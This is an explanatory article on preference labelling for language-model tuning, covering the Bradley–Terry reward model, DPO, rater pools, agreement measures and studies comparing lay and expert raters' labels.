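# Non-expert feedback for tuning language models: when it is good enough and where label quality breaks down

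## How preference labels are collected and what they train

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Developers first train it on a very large body of text, a stage called pretraining. The model learns grammar, facts and a range of styles, but it only continues text and does not reliably do what a user asks, so developers tune it further. In supervised fine-tuning, they collect prompts (questions or instructions like those a user might type) with good answers, and train the model to imitate the answers. In preference tuning, which usually follows, people compare two answers to the same prompt, and developers train the model to produce answers more like the preferred ones.

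The person who compares the answers is a rater, and the record of the choice is a preference label. Lambert writes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook, that people are asked to compare answers mainly because telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. Someone who could never write a sonnet may still be able to tell which of two sonnets is better. Whether this also holds for a tax memo is less obvious, which matters because many preference labels come from lay raters, people without training in the prompt's subject.

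### From one prompt to a tuned model

The running example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) comes from PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries gave feedback on answers from 21 language models. Models were asked who the president of South Africa is. One answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, and added that political positions can change and that a recent source is worth checking. The participant preferred the Ramaphosa answer. The resulting label consists of the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer. It doesn't record the reason for the choice, and the participant may have known who the president was, looked it up, or just liked the longer and more careful reply.

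In PRISM the two answers came from different models. A developer tuning one model usually draws both from that model or its close relatives. The same prompt can yield different answers because the model picks each word partly at random. Some projects ask for more than one choice per prompt. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the OpenAI paper behind InstructGPT, had raters rank four to nine answers at a time, which gives 6 to 36 pairs. Those pairs overlap heavily, so counting them overstates how much separate human judgement a dataset holds. When the team shuffled them all into one dataset, the model trained on it overfitted in a single pass.

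No team can collect a human choice for every answer a model might give. Developers therefore train a second model, the reward model, to predict the choices. It is typically a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number, the score r. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons:

P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

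Suppose the reward model scores the Ramaphosa answer at 1.2 and the Zuma answer at 0.2. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the formula predicts that raters will choose Ramaphosa about 73 times in 100. A difference of 3 would make it 95 times in 100, and a difference of 0 would make it 50. Adding 10 to both scores doesn't change the prediction, because the formula uses only the difference between them. The formula also allows for disagreement among honest raters, since at a difference of 1 it predicts that they will choose the lower-scored answer more than a quarter of the time.

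Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each label, the loss (the quantity that training pushes down) is

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

With the scores above, the label "Ramaphosa preferred" has a loss of 0.31. The formula treats a mistaken click the same as a considered judgement. If the rater had clicked the wrong button, the same scores would give a loss of 1.31, and training would bring the two scores closer together and eventually reverse their order.

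The last step changes the language model itself, which at this stage goes by the name of the policy. The policy answers a fresh prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The whole procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Left alone, the policy would drift towards odd text that happens to score well, so developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

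maximise: average score − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Ouyang and colleagues ran this step on 31,000 prompts without human labels. The raters affected training on those prompts only through the reward model, which had to generalize from their choices to answers no rater had seen.

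Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that developers can use the same prompts, chosen answers and rejected answers to train the policy without a reward model. Their method, DPO, uses the fact that, for the policy that best solves the penalised objective above, an answer's score equals β times the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability for that answer and the starting model's, plus a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt. The shared term cancels when two answers are compared, so substituting the scores into the Bradley–Terry formula gives a loss on the policy itself, −log σ(β log[π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)]), where π is the policy's probability for an answer and π₀ is the starting model's. Each update raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with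 the most weight on pairs that the policy currently ranks the wrong way round.

### Who the raters are

Whether a rater is an expert depends on the prompt. A cardiologist is a domain expert on a question about beta blockers but a lay rater on one about a compiler error. The basic Bradley–Terry model does not account for this, because it gives every rater the same choice probabilities. Liu and colleagues describe a common fix, which is to multiply the score difference by a reliability number for each rater. With the earlier score difference of 1, a rater with reliability 2 picks the better answer 88% of the time, and one with reliability 0.25 picks it 56% of the time. They add that one number per rater is still too crude, because a rater can be dependable on some types of prompt and poor on others, and they cite newer models in which reliability varies with the type of prompt.

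Projects seldom recruit by prompt, however. They recruit from pools, and the pools differ a good deal.

Crowdworkers do small paid tasks through an online marketplace, often with little training from the developer. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic's researchers used Mechanical Turk and Upwork. They kept workers who wrote varied and sophisticated conversations, guessing that good writers would also be good judges, and did not filter by label quality. They later found that workers and researchers agreed on only about 63% of comparisons. The researchers had not expected workers to do much fact-checking, and workers often preferred answers containing broken web links.

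Trained generalist contractors are also lay raters on most specialist prompts, but the developer has selected them and taught them the task. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Candidates who passed a screening test went through onboarding, worked from detailed written instructions and could ask the researchers about hard cases in a shared chat room. Such training teaches contractors what the developer considers a good answer, but it doesn't give them specialist knowledge, such as medicine.

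Ordinary users give feedback by clicking a thumb up or down under a single answer, or by choosing between two answers on a site such as Arena, where visitors compare anonymous models and may declare a tie. Users know what they wanted because they wrote the prompt, whereas hired raters have to guess. Users' clicks can still be noisy. Lambert reproduces a pair of answers that ChatGPT once offered for comparison, which were so similar in content that a choice between them would carry little information.

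Domain experts have professional or graduate-level knowledge of the prompt's subject. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) built a public dataset for NVIDIA, using separate pools of raters for different kinds of prompt. Raters of science and mathematics prompts needed a degree in a relevant subject, raters of code needed work experience in software engineering, and raters of prompts in other languages needed fluency. The requirements for raters of general prompts were lower. More than 6,400 people produced about 40,000 labelled pairs, 46% of them general. Fluency qualifies a rater to judge language, but a fluent Korean speaker rating a Korean answer about contract law is still a lay rater of the law.

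### Early and later rounds

Preference tuning usually happens in rounds. Developers collect labels, tune the policy, sample answers from the improved policy and collect labels on those. Early-stage tuning means the first of these rounds, after the model has learned from examples to follow instructions and while its answers still differ widely in quality.

Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) is among the fullest public accounts of such a sequence. Raters delivered labels in weekly batches, more than a million comparisons in all, and the developers trained five successive RLHF versions. They needed fresh labels because a reward model trained on an earlier version's answers is less accurate on a later version's. The raters also recorded how much better the preferred answer was. The reward model for helpfulness predicted their choice 81% of the time on pairs marked "significantly better", but only 55% of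 the time on pairs marked "negligibly better" or "unsure", where guessing would be right 50% of the time. Raters also agreed with one another less on close pairs, which made up a sharply growing share of the data as the policy improved.

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, raters choose the better answer less often as the gap in quality shrinks, even if the same people work just as carefully. When one answer follows the instruction and the other ignores it, the better one gets 88% of choices if the difference in scores is 2. When both are competent and the difference is 0.2, it gets 55%. Later rounds, where the answers are closer in quality, are therefore harder for everyone, including experts, and a result obtained with lay raters on early pairs may not hold for them. Meta's experience is more encouraging for the early rounds, since its developers judged that accuracy on clearly different pairs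 mattered most for improving the model.

Where "early" ends depends on the model and the kind of prompt more than on the date. Ouyang and colleagues started from GPT-3 and answers written by contractors. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that NVIDIA builds much of the supervised fine-tuning data for its current open models from answers by other strong models. A model trained on such data may give everyday answers of nearly even quality before any preference labels are collected, while its answers in a neglected language or a narrow specialty still vary a great deal.

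### What makes a label usable

People who call lay labels "good enough" may mean that the labels match what experts would have chosen, or that they are consistent, so that another rater, or the same rater a week later, would give the same ones. Or they may mean that tuning a model on the labels improves it.

Labels can easily have one of these properties without the others. If every rater in a pool favours the longer answer, the labels are consistent but may be wrong about the content. Labels with many scattered mistakes can individually match experts poorly but still improve a model, because the mistakes partly cancel out. Someone must also judge whether the model has improved. Ouyang and colleagues relied mainly on raters' preferences for this. They repeated the test with a second group who had produced none of the training data, but that group came from the same vendors, so the test would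 not have revealed a blind spot common to such raters.

Agreement with experts is not always the right target. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes projects by what raters' judgements are meant to represent. In some, raters apply the designers' own standards to cases the designers have no time to judge, so their labels should be checked against the designers' answers. In others, raters supply evidence about a matter of fact, so they should be chosen for their knowledge of the subject. But a developer may instead want to learn what the public finds offensive, or to let a representative group decide how a model should behave. Disagreement between raters is then part of the finding, and Coyne argues that neither an answer key nor a high rate of agreement is a suitable test.

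Where consistency is the aim, the simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same label. Ouyang and colleagues report 72.6% among the raters who made their training data. The trouble with the raw percentage is that two people flipping coins agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

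If two raters agree on 75% of two-way choices and each picks the first answer half the time, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is (0.75 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. If both raters instead pick the first answer 80% of the time, chance agreement rises to 68% (0.8² + 0.2²), and the same 75% gives a kappa of only 0.22. Assuming raters pick each answer equally often, the 72.6% agreement at OpenAI corresponds to a kappa of about 0.45, and the 63% between Anthropic's workers and researchers to about 0.26. Krippendorff's alpha applies the same kind of correction to larger groups in which not everyone labels every item.

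Both measures differ from accuracy. Two raters who each pick the better answer 85% of the time, and whose errors are independent, agree on about 75% of pairs. Raters who share a misconception can agree on every pair, including the ones they label wrongly.

A published kappa also depends on how the team computed it. Wang and colleagues report 0.89 for their dataset, which seems far above the figures just given, but they used a weighted kappa on a six-step scale from "A much better" to "B much better". This penalizes a one-step difference only slightly and a complete reversal heavily. They also collected three to five labels per pair, kept the three that agreed best, and dropped the pair if even those three lay far apart, so the kappa covers only the labels that remained. It is nearly identical for the general pool (0.896) and the science pool (0.894). Both sets of filtered labels are therefore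 consistent, but the kappas don't measure how often a lay rater would have matched a scientist on the science prompts.

### Preference data in 2026

Human comparisons are now one source of training signal among several. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) gives a detailed example. After supervised fine-tuning, the developers trained the model on tasks that mostly have automatic checks: unit tests for code, known answers in mathematics, and a required format for structured output. RLHF followed, then another round of checkable tasks. The reward model for the RLHF step was a large language model that writes out the strengths and weaknesses of two answers before scoring them. The developers trained it by rewarding it for matching scores in a mixture of HelpSteer3 labels, votes by Arena users and synthetic safety data. Much of its training data therefore came from the judgments of paid generalists,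 specialists and passing users. The policy wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and the reward model compared each answer with its neighbour in a ring, which took 16 comparisons instead of the 120 needed to cover all possible pairs. The October 2026 report, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, describes a different sequence for the larger of its two models: supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, the training of specialist teacher models, and a last step that merges the teachers into one student. For the smaller model it lists only the first two steps.

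Automatic checks can also produce preference labels without a rater. A developer can pair a correct solution to a mathematics problem with an incorrect one, or a poem that follows an instruction about its first letters with one written without that instruction. But these checks cover only what a program can verify, and a verified answer may still be unhelpful, unsafe or badly worded. Liu and colleagues therefore treat the checks as a complement to human feedback.

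Experts increasingly contribute by writing tasks and rubrics, which are sets of written criteria for grading answers. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes training with rewards from automatic checks or rubrics as a standard stage. Its experiments trained the model on five datasets of expert-built tasks from Surge AI separately, and the software engineering set raised the model's score on one coding benchmark from 86.9% to 92.1%. Where no automatic check exists, rubrics and pairwise preferences are the two dominant signals, according to *JudgmentBench* (2026). Much work on rubrics assumes that criteria a model derives from a reference answer are about as informative as criteria an expert writes. *JudgmentBench* treats that as an open question in professions where the reference answers are themselves disputed.

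A single dataset can also combine these methods. For *LegalRewardBench* (2026), annotators with legal training wrote rubrics, fixed rules scored the tasks with checkable results (such as predicting a criminal sentence), and a language model scored the rest against the rubrics. A person then examined each pair, and the developers kept only those on which the human and automatic verdicts matched. This filter produces clean labels but discards the cases where the two disagree.

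An LLM judge, a language model asked to choose between two answers in place of a person, is the cheapest substitute. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) finds that LLM judges and people have substantially different preference patterns on long answers with references, and that the differences vary by dataset. In some cases the judges responded to surface features such as the length of the answer or the year of a cited work.

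Lambert notes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown, and that as of 2026 no open model has been released with both its full human preference data and an account of how that data was collected. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) reviewed the documentation of six model families from five companies and found that it mostly describes the format of the comparisons well. It contains little about how the companies choose and train raters or about the raters' backgrounds, and recent documents disclose less than early ones. The public evidence on lay raters therefore comes largely from a few projects from 2022 and 2023, NVIDIA's open datasets and academic experiments.

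## How lay and expert judgements compare on the same answers

Researchers can compare lay raters with domain experts fairly only if both groups judge the same pairs of answers and the dataset records who gave each label. Few public datasets meet both conditions. In PRISM, each conversation belongs to one participant, so no two people rate the same item. NVIDIA first released HelpSteer2, the predecessor of HelpSteer3, with its raters' scores already combined.

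The main exception is MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 pairs of answers from six models. Each pair has four labels, two from ordinary crowdworkers and two from screened domain experts. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) count 227 raters and 5,323 prompts in the dataset in *ResponseRank*. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, used the labels to measure how often the two groups disagree and what their disagreement affects.

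### Crowdworkers and experts on MultiPref

Two crowdworkers and two experts labelled each pair, so each pool has a majority label only when its two members agree. The two experts disagreed on 50.1% of pairs, which means that for about half the dataset the "expert label" depends on the rule the analyst uses to break a split. Jha therefore based the main results on the 2,885 pairs (27.6%) where the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. The pools gave different labels on 23.6% of those pairs. They chose opposite winners on 9.2%, and on the other 14.4% one pool chose a tie and the other chose a winner.

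The reversal rate depends heavily on the rule for handling split votes. Suppose the experts split between answers A and B while both crowdworkers choose B. If every such split goes to A, the pair counts as a reversal, even though one expert agreed with the crowdworkers. If splits count as ties, it doesn't. Over all 10,461 pairs, the first kind of rule gives a reversal rate of 29.8% and the second gives 2.5%. The 2.5% and 9.2% figures count the same 265 or so pairs but divide by different totals, because when splits are ties, the pools can choose opposite winners only if both are unanimous. Jha regards 9.2% as a lower bound, since pairs on which everyone in a pool agrees are probably easier.

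Ordinary disagreement between individuals, rather than expertise, could produce much of this gap. If two experts disagree on half of all pairs, two separate teams of experts would sometimes reverse each other too. MultiPref has only two experts per pair, so it cannot show how often this would happen, but a rough calculation gives an estimate. Suppose that on any pair, every rater, lay or expert, has a two-thirds chance of choosing one particular answer, a one-sixth chance of choosing the other and a one-sixth chance of declaring a tie. Two such raters agree half the time. Two unanimous teams of two would give different labels on about 20% of pairs and name opposite winners on about 10%, which is close to what Jha found between crowdworkers and experts. The calculation is crude because real pairs vary in difficulty, and the expected rates fall if many of them are easy.

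Jha's second dataset, MT-Bench, supports this reading. It is a set of test questions for chatbots, and for some comparisons two non-lay pools, the benchmark's authors and separately recruited experts, judged the same answers. On 246 comparisons where each pool was unanimous, the two gave different labels 30.5% of the time and named opposite winners 8.5% of the time. The two expert pools therefore diverged about as much as crowdworkers and experts did on MultiPref.

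Jha sorted the MultiPref pairs by the gap in overall quality between the two models and found that lay and expert judgements diverged at nearly the same rate in each third: 48.1%, 50.3% and 51.4%. This is weaker evidence than it looks that the two groups disagree as often on clear calls as on close ones. Rates that high match the rate for the whole dataset when a rule is used to break ties, and such rules add disagreements of their own. Also, a strong model and a weak one can give equally good answers to an easy question, so the gap between models is a poor guide to the gap between two particular answers. The result is therefore compatible with Meta's finding that raters agree less on pairs they reported as close.

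### Why six models kept their order

Jha also ranked MultiPref's six models by win rate, once with the crowd's labels and once with the experts', and got the same ranking both times. Each model's win rate averages over about 3,500 comparisons, and when one reversal takes a win from a model, another usually gives one back.

The offsetting is incomplete. Changing pools moved the models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1.9. By a rough estimate, chance alone would give a spread of about one point with this many comparisons, so the pools probably do differ somewhat in which models they favour. Two neighbours in the ranking trade places only if the lower one gains on the higher one by more than the gap between them. The difference between two models' shifts has a standard deviation of 2.6 points, and the gaps between neighbours were 11.1, 2.9,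 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points. The pair 0.8 points apart had a 38% chance of swapping but did not.

Longer rankings are more likely to change. If ten models share the same range of win rates, neighbours are about 2.2 points apart and each neighbouring pair has roughly a 20% chance of swapping. The chance that none of the nine pairs swaps is about 0.8 to the ninth power, or 14%, so there is an 86% chance that at least one model changes place. With twenty models, the gap falls to 1.1 points and a change is almost certain (99.97%). Public leaderboards often list more than twenty models, and the strongest tend to have similar scores.

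Jha puts the chance of any change in the ranking of six models at 28%. This is inconsistent with the 38% for the closest pair, since a ranking is at least as likely to change as any one pair within it. The 28% assumes evenly spaced models, which these were not. Repeatedly resampling the pairs also gave 28%, but resampling the same labels is not equivalent to hiring new raters. The exact probabilities therefore deserve little weight, but a ranking is more likely to change when more models fall in the same range, because the gaps between them are smaller.

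A stable ranking also doesn't show that individual labels are stable. A reward model learns from individual pairs, and Jha suspects that the choice of pool matters more for training one than for producing a ranking, but the study did not train a reward model. It did test LLM judges, which developers often validate by checking how frequently they match human labels on single pairs.

### Which pool LLM judges resemble

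Jha gave 2,500 answer pairs from MultiPref to three openly available models, two from Alibaba's Qwen family and one from Google's Gemma family. Each model judged every pair twice, once with the answers in each order. On pairs where its verdict stayed the same, each model matched the crowd's majority more often than the experts', by 6.9, 5.2 and 3.7 percentage points. No model matched either group closely, and the highest rate of agreement was 53.8%. Across all 2,500 pairs, the gap shrank to between 2.2 and 4.3 points, and for two of the models it was within the margin of error.

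Nobody knows why the judges lean towards the crowd. Jha first attributed the lean to random errors by the judges. Such errors would blur any preference for one pool, so the most consistent judge should have shown the largest lean. Instead, the largest lean came from the least consistent judge, which changed its verdict on 44.6% of pairs when the answers swapped places. The most consistent judge, which changed its verdict on 23.7%, leaned least. Jha withdrew the explanation. Developers may also tune open models largely on crowdworkers' labels, which would have trained the judges to favour what the crowd prefers. Jha could not test this without access to the three models' training records.

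Whatever the cause, a developer who reports that a judge "agrees with humans" 75% of the time would get a different number with different human raters. But this effect is modest compared with the judges' own instability. One of the Qwen models changed its label on more than half of 500 pairs when it was asked for only a digit instead of a small structured record, with everything else held fixed.

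### Trained raters, the public and ties

An earlier test found a similar rate of mismatch and far fewer reversals. Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, had two groups label 209 pairs of answers from Baichuan2-13B, a Chinese model released in 2023. The prompts covered general knowledge, logic, tables and mathematics. One group was made up of highly educated staff with several rounds of annotation training, and the other of people hired from the general public. The paper calls the staff experts but does not match them to prompts by subject, as a comparison with domain experts would require.

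The lay and expert groups gave the same label on 70% of pairs and chose opposite winners on only 4.5%. On the remaining quarter, one group chose a winner and the other called the answers equal. Most disagreements were therefore about whether the answers differed enough to pick a winner.

Yan and colleagues also give figures for "only" the pairs labelled better or worse: the two groups gave the same label to 77% and opposite labels to 6.5%. These add up to 83.5%, so this subset must still include pairs that one group called a tie. Without those pairs, the groups picked the same winner about 92% of the time (77 out of 83.5). The same test can therefore be described as showing 70% or 92% agreement, and either figure is hard to interpret without knowing how ties were treated.

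A third comparison, in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023), falls in the same range. Experts and crowdworkers compared answers from two versions of a chatbot, with ties allowed.

| Raters compared | Same label | Opposite winners |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers and screened experts, MultiPref (unanimous pairs) | 76.4% | 9.2% |
| Benchmark authors and recruited experts, MT-Bench (unanimous pairs) | 69.5% | 8.5% |
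| Public and trained staff, 209 pairs | 70% | 4.5% |
| Crowdworkers and experts, chatbot dialogue | 86% | 6.5% |

For training, the last column matters most. A reversed label trains the reward model in the wrong direction, whereas a tie in place of a win often only removes a pair, since many methods, including that of Kaufmann and colleagues, discard ties. If a project forces raters to choose, they will guess on some pairs they would have called ties, and the rate of opposite labels will rise even though their judgement is no worse. All four tests also mix many kinds of prompt, so they could hide wider gaps in medicine, code or professional writing.

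Yan and colleagues found the reverse of Jha's result when they tested GPT-4 as a judge on 85 of the pairs. It matched the trained staff on 64% and the public on 44%. Neither figure is a general rate of agreement, because the team deliberately picked pairs on which the two groups tended to differ. The paper nonetheless compares the 64% with the 70% agreement between the human groups, as if people had done better than GPT-4 on the same test. The groups must have agreed on some of the 85 pairs, because GPT-4 could match only one group wherever they differed, and its two percentages add up to more than 100. One model, one company's staff and a hand-picked sample are too little evidence to overturn Jha's result, but they do suggest that LLM judges may not generally side with the crowd over experts.

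### Chatbot Arena's check against experts

The best-known early check is in *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the paper behind the voting site now called Arena. The researchers randomly selected 160 of the site's contests between GPT-4 Turbo and one of two weaker models, and asked graduate students at Berkeley to judge them again without seeing the visitors' votes. The students were told to check facts with a search engine and took three to five minutes per pair of answers.

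Anonymous visitors agreed with the two expert students 73% to 83% of the time. In contests against Llama 2 13B, the students agreed with each other 89.8% of the time, while visitors agreed with one student 72.8% of the time and the other 77.8%. In contests against GPT-3.5 Turbo, the students agreed with each other 79.4% of the time, while visitors agreed with one 73.8% of the time and the other 83.1%, so one student agreed with the visitors more often than with the other student.

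The researchers attributed most of the disagreement between students to prompts without a correct answer, where either choice was defensible. They estimated the extra gap between visitors and students at five to ten points and attributed it mostly to visitors making mistakes or overlooking factual errors. That estimate is fair as an average, but the gap was about 14 points in one set and one point in the other.

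Visitors also preferred the stronger model less often than the students did. GPT-4 Turbo beat Llama 2 in 81.2% of visitors' votes, compared with 89.4% and 86.9% of the students' judgements. The difference between visitors and students was similar or larger when GPT-4 Turbo was compared with GPT-3.5. Scattered mistakes would have this effect, because they move any uneven result closer to 50%. They don't change the order of the models, which was what the site's operators needed.

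The check doesn't isolate the effect of expertise, because besides their education the students had search engines, instructions to use them and several minutes per pair. Lay raters given the same tools and time might have closed part of the gap. The visitors, however, had the advantage of judging answers to their own questions. The check was also done when leading models made more obvious mistakes, and errors in current models' answers are likely to be harder for both groups to spot.

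### Error and taste

If experts often disagree, some disagreements must have a cause other than ignorance. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, looked for the causes in two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They counted a pair of answers as contested when raters disagreed about which was better and at least one rater had more than a slight preference. In MultiPref 39% of pairs were contested, and in HelpSteer2 24% were. They read 100 contested pairs from each dataset to draw up a list of ten possible causes. Three of the researchers then classified 50 more pairs from each dataset to test the list.

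Length was the most common cause of disagreement, playing a part in 38% of the contested pairs from MultiPref and 44% of those from HelpSteer2. On whether to give a gold or silver necklace, some raters preferred a 53-word answer and others a 356-word one. Format played a part in 20% of the contested MultiPref pairs and 32% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, and ambiguous prompts in 20% and 22%. Asked to "pretend you are a postgresql server", one model described itself as a database and another printed a command prompt, and both are reasonable readings. MultiPref's raters also often disagreed about refusals, including which of two ways of declining was better.

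Errors in the answers contributed to disagreement in 14% of the contested pairs from MultiPref and 24% of those from HelpSteer2. Taste alone does not necessarily explain the rest. The categories overlap, and the shares in each dataset add up to about 160%, so a typical contested pair had more than one cause. For example, raters may disagree about both the length of an answer and whether a mistake in it matters. The classification also depended on judgement, and the three researchers agreed only moderately, with a kappa just under 0.6.

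If 39% of MultiPref pairs are contested and errors play a part in 14% of those, then errors contributed to a visible dispute in about 5% of all pairs. For HelpSteer2 the figure is about 6%. Both are lower bounds on how often subject knowledge could help, because if every rater misses a false statement, they all agree and the pair never enters the analysis. The researchers might also have missed errors in specialist answers when they sorted the causes of disagreement. They didn't break the causes down by rater pool, so the results don't show whether MultiPref's experts noticed errors that its crowdworkers missed.

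Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual taste and that developers are wrong to treat it as noise. Results from Kaufmann and colleagues give some support to treating it as information. They trained a reward model on MultiPref to score two answers further apart when the four raters agreed about them. This improved its score on RewardBench 2, an outside test of reward models, by 3.0 points over standard training. Using how strongly each rater said they preferred an answer improved it by only 0.6 points, which could be chance. Agreement among the four raters therefore seems to be a better measure of the distance between two answers than any one rater's stated strength of preference.

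### Whether a rater would choose the same again

Taste can explain a disagreement only if each person's taste is fairly stable. The most direct test is to show raters the same pair of answers again after they have had time to forget it. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) did this with ten people recruited online, who after three days repeated 75 comparisons between answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The figure was 73.9% when they had first called one answer much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better.

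A rater who repeats a two-way choice 68% of the time behaves like someone who has a settled preference and reports it correctly 80% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, ignoring ties). An expert who shared this preference exactly and never wavered would then match the rater's labels only 80% of the time. Some of the mismatch between pools must come from this inconsistency, though with 75 comparisons the true repeat rate could easily be ten points higher or lower, and about seven repeats per person are too few to estimate any individual's reliability. More knowledge would not obviously have helped, because people were judging answers to their own questions and nobody was better placed to say which answer they preferred.

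Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that developers should ask whether a label records a preference at all before deciding how to combine it with others. They draw on survey research going back to 1964, when the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave nearly unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart. It seemed that many had no opinion and answered to be cooperative.

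The paper sorts responses into four types. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no preference but is required to respond. A constructed preference is one that a person forms on the spot from whatever stands out, so it may be different next time. A measurement artifact results from a failure of the procedure, such as misreading an answer. A genuine preference reflects what the person values, though it may not yet be firm. The paper proposes discarding the first type, improving the questions that produce the second, fixing the task or screening raters for the third, and training on the last.

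The researchers also examined repeated ratings in PRISM, where some participants had scored the same prompt and answer more than once on a 100-point scale. One participant greeted a model with "Hello", received "Hi there! How can I help you today?" and scored this reply 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers call this a non-attitude, because a greeting gives people little to have a preference about. Another participant gave 87 points one time and 54 another to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. They call this a constructed preference, because the reply can be read as either balanced or evasive. A third participant gave 47 points and then 1 to a reply that only repeated the prompt, which suggests a careless reading the first time.

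Of 44 such cases, the authors judged 57% to be non-attitudes, 32% constructed preferences, 9% artifacts and one case (2%) a genuine preference. These shares do not describe preference data in general, because the authors chose the 44 for differences of at least 15 points. It is also unclear how common such differences are in PRISM. The figure is 20% of pairs of near-identical items in the main text, but 55% in an appendix that applies the same thresholds to a much larger set of pairs. Some of the variation may also be legitimate. As the authors note, PRISM participants scored replies within whole conversations, and a "you're welcome" at the end of a bad conversation may deserve a lower score than the same words after a good one.

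#### Changed wording and order

People with settled preferences should also give similar scores when a prompt is reworded. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people scored how harmful various requests to a model would be, Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of prompts they considered equivalent. A rater's two scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. The rate was 24.2% for two requests about overriding a reactor's safety systems, where one rater gave scores of 100 and 0, but only 5.0% for two innocuous questions about bankers' education. Technical wording evidently made scores less consistent than plain wording did. The average rate could change a good deal with other examples, because there were only three pairs and a single researcher chose them all. In 70.8% of cases the two scores were within 15 points of each other, so raters mostly did treat the paired prompts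 as equivalent.

The order of the options can also affect people's choices without their noticing. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes an experiment by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson in which shoppers chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. None mentioned position, and they explained their choice by differences that did not exist.

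Wu's own experiment tested whether raters notice when a choice they have just made is swapped. Fifty people recruited online compared pairs of chatbot answers and explained each choice on the next page. Four times per person, that page showed the rejected answer under a heading that labelled it as the one they had chosen. Participants failed to notice 91% of the swaps, and many went on to praise the rejected answer. One participant had chosen a passable explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. The participant was then shown the rejected answer, which was muddled and described Lucifer as a planet, and praised its "specific and accurate information".

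The page showed only one answer, so participants could not compare again, and people generally trust a form to record what they clicked. The result therefore does not show that 91% of the original choices were arbitrary. Some explanations fitted the answer the person had really chosen, which suggests that they retained some of their first judgement. Many projects ask raters to justify their labels as a safeguard, but the experiment weakens the case for this, because a fluent justification is poor evidence that the rater had that reason, or even that preference, a minute earlier.

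#### What happens when less steady raters are removed

The most quoted results in the paper by Ghafouri and colleagues concern the consequences for safety labels. After removing the less consistent raters from PluriHarms, they report, the majority verdict on whether a request is harmful flips for 18.6% of prompts, and average scores shift by 13 points on the 100-point scale. Both results depend on a particular definition of inconsistency. PluriHarms contains no repeated items, so the authors grouped the prompts into themes of harm, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated for each rater and theme:

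inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / variance expected in a random set of the same rater's scores

A ratio well below 1 means the rater scores prompts on the same theme similarly. The paper takes this as a sign of stable values, but prompts within a theme differ, and some deserve higher scores than others. A rater who gives every request about self-harm 95 points will look steadier than one who distinguishes a worried parent's question from a request for instructions, though the second rater may be more thoughtful.

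The 13 points are the difference between the average scores of the steadier and less steady halves of the raters, with the steadier half more severe. The halves are about equal in size, so removing the less steady half would raise the overall average by about half as much, or between six and seven points. In the appendix's simulations with panels of five raters, using only the steadier half changed the majority verdict on 17 prompts, and using only the less steady half changed it on 11. Some prompts are close to the line between harmful and harmless, and their verdicts may flip whenever the panel changes. A comparison with randomly chosen halves would have shown how many flips to expect for this reason, but the authors don't report one.

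The narrower finding that remains is that raters' scores on this measure correlate strongly with their severity (−0.65). Filtering raters on the measure would therefore make safety labels stricter, but not necessarily better. The paper leaves open whether such filtering improves a reward model.

#### Circular preferences

A rater can also be inconsistent without seeing the same pair twice, by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) proposes counting these cycles as a test of consistency, because raters don't have to spend time on repeated items. The paper also explains how a careful rater can produce a cycle. They might prefer the first sentence to the second and the second to the third for their grammar, then prefer the third to the first because it reads more smoothly. Each choice is defensible, but the rater has changed criteria.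 Instructions that name a single criterion should reduce this, whereas asking "which answer is better?" leaves raters free to switch.

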